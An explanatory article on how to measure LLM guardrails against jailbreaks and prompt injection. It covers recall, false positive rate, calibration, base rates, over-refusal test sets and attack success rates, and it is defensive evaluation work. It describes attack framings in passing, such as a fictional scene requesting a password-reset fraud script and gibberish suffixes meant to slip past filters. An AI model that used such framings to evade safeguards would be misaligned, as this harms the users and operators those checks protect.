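# Measuring LLM Guardrails: Which Properties Can Be Quantified and Which Are Judged

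## What a guardrail does and what it means to measure it

A guardrail is a component that developers add to a language model system to check the model's inputs, internal activity or outputs, and to stop or change them if necessary. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They can write some dangerous or illegal content, so their developers train them to refuse certain requests. People get around this training with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model produce content that its training or policy forbids. Guardrails exist largely to catch what the training misses. The protected model is called the target model. Many guardrails contain a second model, called the guard model, which gives the verdict.

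A company choosing a guardrail will want to know how many attacks it stops, how many ordinary users it obstructs and how long it keeps them waiting. All of these come as counts or in units of time. The company will also want to know whether it can fit the guardrail to a new policy, whether the guardrail works with a model rented from somebody else, and whether anyone can explain a given refusal. Here the answer is mostly somebody's opinion, though parts of it now have tests. Much of the vocabulary for both comes from *SoK*, by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), a survey and experiment on guardrails against jailbreaks. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security.)

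### One request, from input to reply

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant. A user types in a phone number and asks for a scene from a play in which a character persuades a call-centre clerk to reset the password on a stranger's account. The user asks for every line of the call to be written out.

The message first goes to an input check. NeMo Guardrails, a software library from the chipmaker NVIDIA, sits between an application and its model. Its input checks can allow, alter or reject a message, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. An alteration can be as small as masking sensitive data, an example from NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. In this example, the check masks the phone number and lets the rest through because the text reads like a request for fiction.

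The target model now receives the prompt. It might refuse by itself, but suppose it writes the scene. An output check scans the response, which now contains the fraud script, before the user sees it. If the check blocks the response, the system discards it and sends a stock refusal; otherwise, the user gets the scene. If the input check had rejected the message, the target model would never have run.

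Wang and colleagues write the check as a function. Assess(G, X) takes a guardrail G and some content X, which may be the prompt P, the response R or the target model's internal features F, and it returns either *allow* or *block*. Another function, JUDGE, returns True when the response fulfils the attacker's harmful goal. An attack on a system with an input check succeeds when

Assess(G, P) = allow **and** JUDGE(R, goal) = True.

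For an output check, Assess takes R instead of P. If an input check is also installed, both must return *allow*. An attack therefore succeeds only if the guardrail passes the content and the target model produces the harm.

Guardrails in practice don't always fit the allow-or-block definition. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more loosely, as an algorithm that determines "if and how" to take some enforcement action on inputs and outputs. This definition covers masking a phone number in a prompt, which has no obvious place in a scheme with only two verdicts. Anyone who counts verdicts under such a scheme has to decide beforehand whether an alteration counts as a block.

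### Guardrails and safety training

Safety training changes the target model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, call this a build-time approach and guardrails a run-time approach. Training adds no overhead to each later answer, as *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) points out, whereas layered guardrail products need extra model calls and a good deal of integration work. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the developer can remove the component and leave the target model unchanged, which is possible with a guardrail but not with training.

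Developers generally use both and add monitoring after release. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. It is meant to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

The border is less clear inside the model. Khatri and colleagues train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations of the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They keep the model's own weights frozen. They present the probe as an alternative to "external guardrails", but it is also a guardrail under Wang and colleagues' definition, which covers detectors that read a model's internals and requires only that the model's weights stay unchanged.

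When the bank's user receives a refusal, it may come from the guardrail or from the target model's training, and both kinds of refusal can look identical on the screen. A count of refusals therefore measures the whole system. To attribute any of them to the guardrail, a tester needs the guardrail's verdicts or a second run without the guardrail.

### Rules, statistics and language models as judges

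What produces the verdict? Wang and colleagues sort the techniques into three families.

Rule-based guardrails compare text with predefined patterns. One tool in the survey looks for personal information with regular expressions, which describe strings of characters such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". Such a rule is fast, and anyone who can read the pattern can see why it fired, but it misses a phone number spelled out in words.

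Model-based guardrails rely on a trained classifier or a statistic. The perplexity filter is the simplest case. A language model assigns each token of the prompt a probability, given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a prompt with n tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high, which is useful because some automated attacks append a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. The filter blocks any prompt above a threshold. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests. It follows that every request on that list passes the filter by construction. The filter detects strange text, and harm only so far as harm arrives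 in strange text.

LLM-based guardrails use a language model to judge whether content is allowed. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a Llama-2-7b model fine-tuned for this purpose. It receives the user's input, the target model's output and a list of forbidden categories, and it returns a verdict and the category that applies. Dong and colleagues note that an operator can adapt it by defining different categories, but that its reliability depends on how well the model interprets them.

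The three families don't correspond to small, medium and large models, since even the perplexity filter in those tests runs on Llama-2-7b. The filter and Llama Guard are classified differently because the filter takes one number from its model, while Llama Guard takes a classification. Some products fit more than one family. Dong and colleagues describe how NeMo Guardrails first uses a nearest-neighbour search, a statistical method, to match a user's message with stored examples, and then calls a language model up to three times to work out the user's intent, the next step and the reply. Wang and colleagues classify it as LLM-based alone, which is a defensible choice but not the only possible one.

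### Six dimensions

Technique is one of six dimensions by which Wang and colleagues sort more than forty guardrails.

| Dimension | Categories | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention stage | Pre-processing, intra-processing, post-processing | Whether the guardrail acts before the target model runs, while it runs or on its output |
| Technical paradigm | Rule-based, model-based, LLM-based | What produces the verdict |
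| Safety granularity | Token, sequence, session | Whether one verdict covers a word or so, a whole prompt or response, or a conversation |
| Reactiveness | Static, dynamic | Whether the guardrail leaves the input alone or alters it |
| Applicability | Works with black-box models, or does not | Whether the guardrail can do without access to the target model's internals |
| Explainability | Yes, no | Whether the guardrail offers a reason or other insight into its verdict |

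Buyers usually know three of these properties by other names. Applicability is the closest match for deployment flexibility, because a company that reaches its model through somebody else's interface cannot use a guardrail that has to read activations. Explainability corresponds to transparency, or at least to the part that concerns single decisions. Reactiveness is the closest match for adaptability, but only a loose one. The introduction to *SoK* describes dynamic guardrails as adaptive rather than predefined, while the formal definition a few pages later depends on whether the guardrail modifies its input. By that definition, a guardrail that scrambles a few letters in every prompt is dynamic, even if nobody has updated it in years.

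### Names, ranks and amounts

All the entries in the middle column of the table are categories. The usual starting point for deciding what arithmetic can be done with them is Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Stevens wrote it after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether it is possible to measure a sensation. He proposed to call any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule a measurement, and then to ask which kind it was.

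On a nominal scale the numerals are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives ranks, as with the hardness of minerals, and leaves the gaps between ranks unknown. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so that multiples mean something. (Between ordinal and ratio Stevens put the interval scale, with equal units but an arbitrary zero. Temperature in Celsius is his example.)

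Delay is measured on a ratio scale, where zero means that the guardrail adds no delay. Suppose a guardrail adds 40, 60 and 200 milliseconds to three requests. The mean is 100 milliseconds, and the longest delay is five times the shortest. In seconds, the mean is 0.1, and the longest delay is still five times the shortest.

The same calculation applied to intervention stage gives a result that depends entirely on how the stages are numbered. If pre-processing is 1, intra-processing is 2 and post-processing is 3, then a guardrail that works before the model and one that works after it have a mean of 2, the number for intra-processing, though neither is an intra-processing guardrail. If the numbers for intra-processing and post-processing are swapped, the mean becomes 1.5, which doesn't correspond to any stage.

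Ranks are easier to misuse, because averaging them looks reasonable. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) proposes an input check that sorts requests into risk tiers. A request to summarize side effects is low risk, and a request to generate new chemical structures while ignoring toxicity filters is high risk. The tiers give an order but not the distance between levels, and the same is true when reviewers grade a guardrail's transparency as low, medium or high. If three reviewers give guardrail A three mediums and guardrail B two lows and a high, coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 gives A an average of 2 and B about 1.7. Coding them as 1, 2 and 10 keeps the same order, but now B averages 4 while A still averages 2. A has the higher median under both codings, which is why Stevens allowed medians for ranks and was wary of means.

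One sound way to get a number from ranks is to set a cut-off and count the results that meet it. In their attack tests, Wang and colleagues have a language model grade each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and they count an attack as successful only if the response gets a 5. The share of 5s doesn't depend on how far apart the grades are, though it does depend on where the cut-off is set.

Stevens's rules have had critics from the start. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using them as a list of forbidden statistics. They retell a 1953 story by Lord in which a professor who sells football numbers is accused of selling low ones to the freshmen. He protests that the numbers are only names. The statistician averages them anyway, which is sensible because the complaint was about their size. Whether a calculation makes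 sense depends on the question, so the scale types are more useful as a warning than as a strict rule. Still, it is hard to think of a question that calls for averaging intervention stages.

Velleman and Wilkinson also ask where percentages belong among the types of measurement scale, which matters for guardrails because error rates are percentages. An error rate of 60% cannot double, because it cannot exceed 100%, whereas a delay has no such limit. Multiples can also mislead when error rates are low. If a guardrail goes from missing 2% of attacks to missing 1%, its misses have halved, but it is equally correct to say that its catch rate rose from 98% to 99%.

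Categories can still be variables in an experiment. To measure how stage affects delay, a tester can install a guard model as an input check, run a set of prompts and record the response times in milliseconds. The tester then installs the same model as an output check and runs the same prompts on the same hardware. Wang and colleagues pose several questions of this kind, such as how much the stage affects delay and how much the technique affects memory use, and they score guardrails on five numerical measures. If the input check is a set of rules and the output check is a language model, both stage and technique have changed, so the tester can't tell which caused a difference in delay.

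### The four outcomes of a check

The most basic numbers about a guardrail come from counting its decisions. A yes-or-no check on a prompt has four possible outcomes, whose names come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) applies this framework to people who watch for rare events. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

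| | Harmful prompts (100) | Harmless prompts (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocks | 80 hits | 45 false alarms |
| Guardrail allows | 20 misses | 855 correct passes |

Psychologists call the last outcome a correct rejection, because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. That name would be confusing for a guardrail, because the guardrail does not reject these prompts.

The hits mean little on their own. A guardrail that blocked everything would score 100 hits out of 100, but it would also raise 900 false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht make the same criticism of research on human attention, where a fall in detections may mean that the observer has become worse at telling signal from noise, or only that they now want more evidence before responding. Researchers can't tell which from detections alone, but they often can if they also count false alarms.

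The counts also depend on a judgement that the table doesn't show. A person or another model had to label each prompt harmful or harmless before the counting began, and two careful people might label the bank user's theatre scene differently. Relabelling ten borderline prompts would change the guardrail's record without any change in its behaviour.

A miss leads to a harmful reply only if the target model complies with the prompt. If the model refuses 15 of the 20 harmful prompts that the guardrail let through and complies with the rest, five harmful replies reach users.

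## Missed harms and false alarms

Guardrail papers rarely print all four counts from such a test. They print rates, which differ in what they divide by. Write TP (true positives) for hits, FN (false negatives) for misses, FP (false positives) for false alarms and TN (true negatives) for correct passes. Then

true positive rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

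precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

In the invented test of 1,000 prompts, the guardrail's recall is 80/100, or 80%, and its FPR is 45/900, or 5%. It blocked 125 prompts, of which 80 were harmful, so its precision is 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score that is low whenever either is low. In this test, F1 is 71%.

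F1 leaves out correct passes, so adding harmless prompts to a test set can lower the score even when the guardrail hasn't changed. Suppose the tester adds 9,000 harmless prompts of the same kind as before. The guardrail still blocks 5% of harmless prompts, so it now raises 495 false alarms. Recall and FPR stay the same, but F1 drops from 71% to 24%. F1 scores from two test sets are therefore hard to compare unless both sets contain the same share of harmful prompts.

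### Moving the threshold

A guard model usually produces a score, and the guardrail blocks whatever falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which adapts guardrails to work on encrypted prompts, describes this comparison as the typical way to reach a decision. In the paper's notation a high score means a harmless prompt, so it helps to check which way the scores run before changing a threshold. JBShield, one of the guardrails the paper adapts, has two thresholds. It compares the target model's internal state with one pattern for toxic content and another for jailbreaks, and it flags a prompt only if both similarities are high enough, so raising either threshold cannot reduce the number of misses.

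Here is what might happen if the operator of the invented guardrail moved its single threshold. The middle row is the test above.

| Threshold | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 135 | 92% | 15% | 41% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 58 | 9 | 58% | 1% | 87% | 69% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 loses 22 hits and avoids 36 false alarms. F1 barely changes, so a buyer who saw only F1 would think the two settings were about equally good, although the 0.5 setting obstructs five times as many harmless users. F1 also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, since each adds one to the denominator. That might suit a filter for swear words, but it makes little sense for a filter that looks for instructions on making nerve agents, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

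A deployer often knows roughly how many ordinary users it is willing to obstruct. It can fix the FPR at, say, 1%, set the threshold to match and measure the recall, which is 58% in the table. Fixing the FPR also lets a deployer compare guardrails whose scores use different scales, because each gets its own threshold.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933 gives a theoretical reason to fix the FPR first. It shows that the test with the highest recall at a given FPR flags a text when the ratio of its probability if harmful to its probability if harmless is large enough. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, around this ratio in *Safety Reconstructed*. The model hides some of the words in a text and reconstructs them twice, once under the label "unsafe" and once under the label "safe". The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged by default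 over three random choices of hidden words. The lemma holds for the true probabilities, but LLaDA-Guard only has estimates, so its performance still has to be measured in tests.

Two guard models can have nearly the same F1 but different false alarm rates. On average over six test sets, LLaDA-Guard had an F1 of 84.9 and WildGuard, an earlier guard model, had 84.8. Lek and colleagues also ran both on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of them and WildGuard 23%.

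Default thresholds can be badly placed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed list of options in a single step, using 125 attacks and 125 harmless prompts. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the smallest classifier, Tev1-0.8B, caught only 9.6% of the attacks. But its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.933, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 93.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Tev1-0.8B ranked the prompts quite well but gave most attacks scores below 0.5.

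AUROC is useful for spotting this sort of problem, but it averages recall over every possible FPR, including FPRs of 40% or 60% that hardly any deployer would accept. Two guardrails can have the same AUROC but very different recall at an FPR of 1%.

### When harm is rare

Half the prompts in Delaunay's test were attacks, but the share in a bank's live traffic is presumably far smaller. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A guardrail with 90% recall blocks 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Of the 10,890 blocked requests, 900 are harmful, so precision is 8.3%. On an evenly split test set, the same guardrail would have a precision of about 99%.

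If π is the share of requests that are harmful, the general formula is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

Cutting the FPR to 0.1% leaves 999 false alarms and raises precision to about 47%. Improving recall raises precision far less. Even with perfect recall, precision would be only 9.1% at an FPR of 1%. When harm is this rare, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that precision depends mostly on the FPR.

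How much a precision of 8.3% matters depends on what the bank does with blocked requests. If it only sends a stock refusal, the FPR is a better measure of the nuisance, because one harmless request in a hundred fails however many attackers there are. But if staff have to review every blocked request, they will read about eleven false alarms for each real case. If the bank suspends accounts automatically, most of the people it suspends will have done nothing wrong.

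### What a clean test can show

A false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to demonstrate. In Delaunay's test, no classifier with at least 4 billion parameters raised a false alarm on the 125 harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval Delaunay gives for the true rate runs from 0 to 2.9%.

The upper end comes from asking how high the true FPR could be before a clean run became too unlikely to believe. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in 125 independent prompts is (1 − p)¹²⁵. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so the upper limit solves

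(1 − p)¹²⁵ = 0.025,

which gives p = 2.9%. In the bank's traffic, an FPR of 2.9% would mean about 29,000 false alarms and a precision of 3%. The limit is looser still for the prompts most likely to cause trouble. Fifty of the 125 were deliberately difficult, with legitimate questions that contained words such as "password" and "override". For those fifty alone, a clean run allows a true rate of up to 7.1%.

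A tester who only cares about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side. As a rule of thumb, the true rate is then probably below 3/n after n clean results. Supporting an FPR below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, or about 3,700 with the two-sided interval that Delaunay used. If there is one false alarm, the one-sided requirement rises from 3,000 to roughly 4,700.

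All of this assumes the prompts are independent draws from the traffic the tester cares about. Three thousand variations on twenty templates would be much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

Recall has the same problem. The best recall among the larger classifiers in this test was 95.2%, or 119 of 125 attacks. The 95% interval for the share of attacks missed is about 2% to 10%, so a reported lead of two or three points over another guardrail could easily be due to chance.

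### Calibration

A guard model's score often looks like a probability. If it gives 0.9 to a thousand prompts, a user might expect about 900 of them to be harmful. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the guard is right. (A score of 0.1 for "harmful" counts as 90% confidence in "harmless".)

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

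calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 verdicts have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10%, or 7%.

A guard can have a low calibration error and still work badly. If 10% of prompts are harmful, a guard that gives every prompt a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but never blocks anything. The measured error also depends on how the verdicts are binned. For one classifier and task, Delaunay got an error of 1.8% with bins of equal width and 3.4% with bins that held equal numbers of verdicts.

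Some numbers labelled "confidence" aren't meant to match accuracy in the first place. Four of the classifiers in that study return a separate confidence field, which Delaunay found to be

1 + (1 / ln K) × Σ pₖ ln pₖ

for K options with probabilities pₖ. This measures how concentrated the probabilities are. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the field gives 0.632, although the classifier's probability for its chosen answer is 0.896. An operator who set a threshold of 0.8 on the wrong field would throw out a verdict that ought to pass.

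*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows why usable scores matter. It compares two guards for assistants that handle both text and images. ResponseGuard, which Na built, returns a probability in a single pass, while GuardReasoner-VL writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict. On harmful responses, their average F1 scores were close, at 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for GuardReasoner-VL.

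ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL produced very different scores. Temperature scaling reduced ResponseGuard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. This method divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant, which makes the scores more or less extreme but keeps their order. GuardReasoner-VL put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when Na limited the false positive rate (FPR) to 1%.

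Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 85 of 100 harmful responses and to 60 of 1,000 harmless ones. The operator wants an FPR of 1%, or at most 10 false alarms. No threshold can separate the 60 from the 85 because they all have the same score, so the operator must either accept all 60 false alarms or miss all 85 harmful responses. In practice, the scores differ slightly, which may be why the reasoning guard kept some of its recall.

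Running the chain several times and counting the votes probably wouldn't produce many intermediate scores with this guard. When Na regenerated the reasoning for the same inputs, only 2.5% of the text verdicts and 7.8% of the image verdicts changed.

Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at an FPR of 1%, so we can't compare it with the reasoning guard's collapse. The two guards also differ in their underlying models and training objectives, and Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks. This is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning always ruins the scores, although Na cites an earlier paper that found a similar loss in other reasoning models.

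With better scores, an operator could pass the least confident verdicts to a slower guard or a person. In another of Na's tests, ResponseGuard set aside the half of its verdicts with the lowest confidence, and the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Lek and colleagues compared the calibration of thirteen guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven test sets. They also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of harm and y is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. A harmless prompt rated 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, and one rated 0.6 adds 0.36, so confident mistakes worsen the Brier score much more than hesitant ones.

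| Guard model | Calibration error, average | Calibration error, PHTest only | Brier score, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 15.1% | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 7.5% | 0.098 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 23.8% | 0.104 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 23.5% | 0.113 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best averages, but its average calibration error is less than one percentage point lower than Llama Guard 3's, and it had the lowest error on only one of the seven sets. "Consistently decent" would be a fairer description than "best calibrated". Three of these four guards did worse on PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts, than they did on average.

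Even a well-calibrated guard can lose its calibration when harm becomes rarer. LLaDA-Guard turns its score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Suppose it gives a prompt a probability of 95% on that assumption, which is odds of 19 to 1. If only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.001/0.999. The probability of harm is then about 1.9%. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that deployers often don't know the true share of harmful requests, which means they don't know how large this correction should be.

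### Which harmless prompts?

An FPR is measured on a particular set of harmless prompts, and the choice of set can matter as much as the choice of guardrail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model processes. They ran the guards on 3,978 standard safe prompts, then on 113 safe prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, and finally on those 113 prompts with the three words removed.

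| Guard | FPR, standard prompts | FPR, with trigger words | FPR, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

On standard prompts, LakeraGuard's false positive rate (FPR) is almost as low as PromptGuard2's and lower than ProtectAI v2's. On prompts with trigger words, its FPR is the highest of the three. A vendor and a critic could therefore publish accurate FPRs for LakeraGuard that differ by a factor of six by choosing different test sets.

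Li and colleagues take the last column as causal evidence that the guards react to particular words rather than to intent. That explanation fits ProtectAI v2, whose FPR falls by 30 points when the words are removed, but it fits LakeraGuard less well. Removing the words closes only about 11 points of the 49-point gap between LakeraGuard's results on the two sets of prompts, so something else about the 113 prompts must also trigger it, perhaps their subjects or phrasing.

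Researchers have built several test sets to provoke false alarms. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many of which use violent words innocently, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. It also has 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, so that a guard can't do well by allowing everything. OR-Bench has about 80,000 automatically generated prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and a selection of about 1,000 hard ones. NotInject tests for false alarms about prompt injection. It has three groups of 113 harmless prompts, with one trigger word per prompt in the first group, two in the second and three in the third.

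Some guardrails raise more false alarms when a prompt contains more trigger words. When Lek and colleagues ran NotInject, the FPR of a Granite Guardian model rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard had no false alarms on any of the 339 NotInject prompts, though its true rate could still be as high as 1.1%, and it had wrongly flagged 12% of PHTest. Its training data concern harmful content, so words such as "ignore" may have little effect on its output.

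To find where a guard changes its verdict, the same researchers revealed XSTest prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded the score after each step. Several guards' scores jumped from low to near certainty when a short phrase appeared. In one example the phrase was "credit card details", and moving it to another place in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

Guards can also flag a harmless response because of the prompt that comes with it. In 250 pairs, Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging responses, showed no increase. A guard should let through a polite refusal of a dangerous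 request, so a test of an output check needs to include such refusals.

Ordinary requests are the right test of how much false alarms will bother ordinary users. Sets such as NotInject are better for finding a specific fault, and they matter a great deal if the users are security engineers who routinely write about passwords. A deployer that knows its mix of requests can combine the results by weighting each FPR by the share of requests it applies to. If 2% of requests resembled Li and colleagues' trigger prompts and the rest resembled their standard ones, LakeraGuard's overall FPR would be 0.98 × 9.1% + 0.02 × 58.5%, or about 10.1%.

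### Refusals on live traffic

A developer with real users can count refusals directly instead of guessing at weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this for its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that screen inputs and outputs for a narrow range of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version. On 1,000,000 requests, that would be 3,800 additional refusals for the first version and 500 refusals for the later one.

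The 2025 figure is a difference between a system with the classifiers and one without them, while the 2026 figure is a rate, so dividing one by the other does not show a sevenfold improvement.

A refusal rate on live traffic isn't an FPR either, because some of the refused requests are harmful, but it does limit how high the FPR can be. False alarms cannot outnumber refusals, so if a guardrail refuses 0.05% of all traffic and nearly all traffic is harmless, its FPR can't be much above 0.05%. This is far lower than the rates on most public test sets, though part of the reason must be the narrow policy. A guardrail that also had to catch insults, fraud and medical misinformation would have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

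Measuring a rate this low takes a lot of data. At 0.05%, a sample of 3,000 requests would contain one or two refusals. Estimating the rate to within about a fifth of its value takes around 100 refusals, or about 200,000 requests. Companies with popular products have that many, but outside researchers usually don't. Live refusals also can't be used to measure recall, because a missed attack leaves no refusal to count.

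### Disputed labels and unfamiliar prompts

Counting refusals needs no labels. Recall and FPR do, and when an FPR is very low, a few wrong labels can dominate it. Suppose that 1% of the prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, and that the guardrail has a true FPR of 0.1% and a recall of 90%. The measured FPR will be

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1.0%,

which is ten times the true rate. Nearly all the apparent false alarms are correct verdicts on mislabelled prompts. Before anyone claims or disputes an FPR of 0.1%, somebody should read the individual false alarms.

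Many of these labels depend on policy, and it isn't always possible to say who is right. PHTest marks some prompts as harmless and others as controversial. Lek and colleagues kept only the harmless ones, which is sensible for measuring false alarms but leaves out the cases that a guardrail's operator and users are most likely to disagree about. In their other test sets, they merged all labels for harmful, toxic or policy-violating text into one label, "unsafe", so a guard that follows a narrower policy will lose points for verdicts that its own rules require. Na similarly cautions that scores on such benchmarks measure agreement with the given labels and are better for comparing guards than for predicting error rates in deployment.

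A guard model may also score well because its training data includes or resembles the test prompts. If test prompts have leaked into the training data, the model can get them right and still fail on slightly different ones. Outsiders often can't check for this, because the developers of some guard models don't publish their training data. Even without a leak, a milder version of the problem arises when the training and test examples come from the same source. Na trained ResponseGuard on 123,093 examples from the same public release that supplied the test suite, and GuardReasoner-VL used the same training examples. The shared training data makes the comparison between the two guards fairer, but the results don't show how well either would do on prompts from other sources.

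Delaunay shows what can go wrong, though on a task other than guarding. The classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary sentence pairs, Tev1-0.8B was right 86.3% of the time. On pairs designed to mislead classifiers that rely on overlapping words, its accuracy fell to 66.3%, while its average confidence was still 87.6%. Its calibration error rose from 3.7% to 21.3%. This drop is not inevitable, since the larger Tev1-4B was right 93.3% of the time on both sets.

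Temperature scaling reversed most of the loss in Tev1-0.8B's calibration, cutting the error from 21.3% to 4.2%. But Delaunay fitted the temperature to labelled examples from the difficult set, and a deployer has no labelled examples of a new kind of prompt when it first appears.

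## How much protection the guardrail adds to the model

Recall and the false positive rate describe the guardrail by itself. A bank that installs one cares more about the whole system's output, and the target model already refuses many attacks on its own. A guardrail that blocks only those attacks prevents no additional harm, even if its recall is high.

### Attack success rate and pass guardrail rate

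Suppose a tester sends N attacks to a guarded system. For attack i, let aᵢ be 1 if the guardrail lets it through and 0 if it doesn't. Let hᵢ be 1 if the target model's response is harmful, or would be if the model ran, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) and the pass guardrail rate (PGR) are then

ASR = (1/N) × Σ aᵢhᵢ

PGR = (1/N) × Σ aᵢ.

The ASR can't exceed the PGR. The gap between them is the share of attacks that get past the guardrail but fail against the model. In the earlier test with 100 harmful prompts, the guardrail let 20 through and the model refused 15 of those, so the PGR was 20% and the ASR 5%.

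Neither rate shows how much the guardrail helped. For that, the tester needs an unguarded baseline, which is the ASR of the same attacks on the same model with the guardrail switched off. If the guardrail only allows or blocks, and the model answers each prompt the same way both times, the improvement is

unguarded ASR − guarded ASR = (1/N) × Σ (1 − aᵢ)hᵢ.

The right-hand side is the share of attacks that the guardrail blocks and the model would have complied with. Here is the same guardrail in front of two invented models:

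| Out of 100 attacks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without the guardrail | 45 | 6 |
| Attacks the guardrail blocks | 80 | 80 |
| Successes with the guardrail | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks that prevented a success | 40 | 1 |

The two models have the same PGR and the same guarded ASR. But with model B, 79 of the 80 blocks stopped attacks that would have failed anyway, so those blocks did not make its users any safer. They may still have some value, since an input check saves the cost of running the model and the bank might switch to a weaker model next year.

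### Nine attacks on Llama 3

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with nine attack methods, including some that spread a request over several messages. Their target was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Meta released the target in April 2024, so it is old by the standards of the field. These are some of the averages over the nine methods:

| Guardrail | Mean ASR | Change from unguarded |
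|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | |
| Perplexity filter | 0.239 | +0.002 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.303 | +0.066 |
| Llama Guard, before the model | 0.227 | −0.010 |
| Llama Guard, after the model | 0.225 | −0.012 |
| GuardReasoner, before the model | 0.135 | −0.102 |

More than three quarters of the attacks failed with no guardrail at all. The perplexity filter had a PGR of 0.958, so it blocked about one attack in 24, but the ASR rose very slightly. A filter that only blocks cannot make a model more harmful, so the increase presumably comes from chance variation in the attacks, the responses or the judge's grades.

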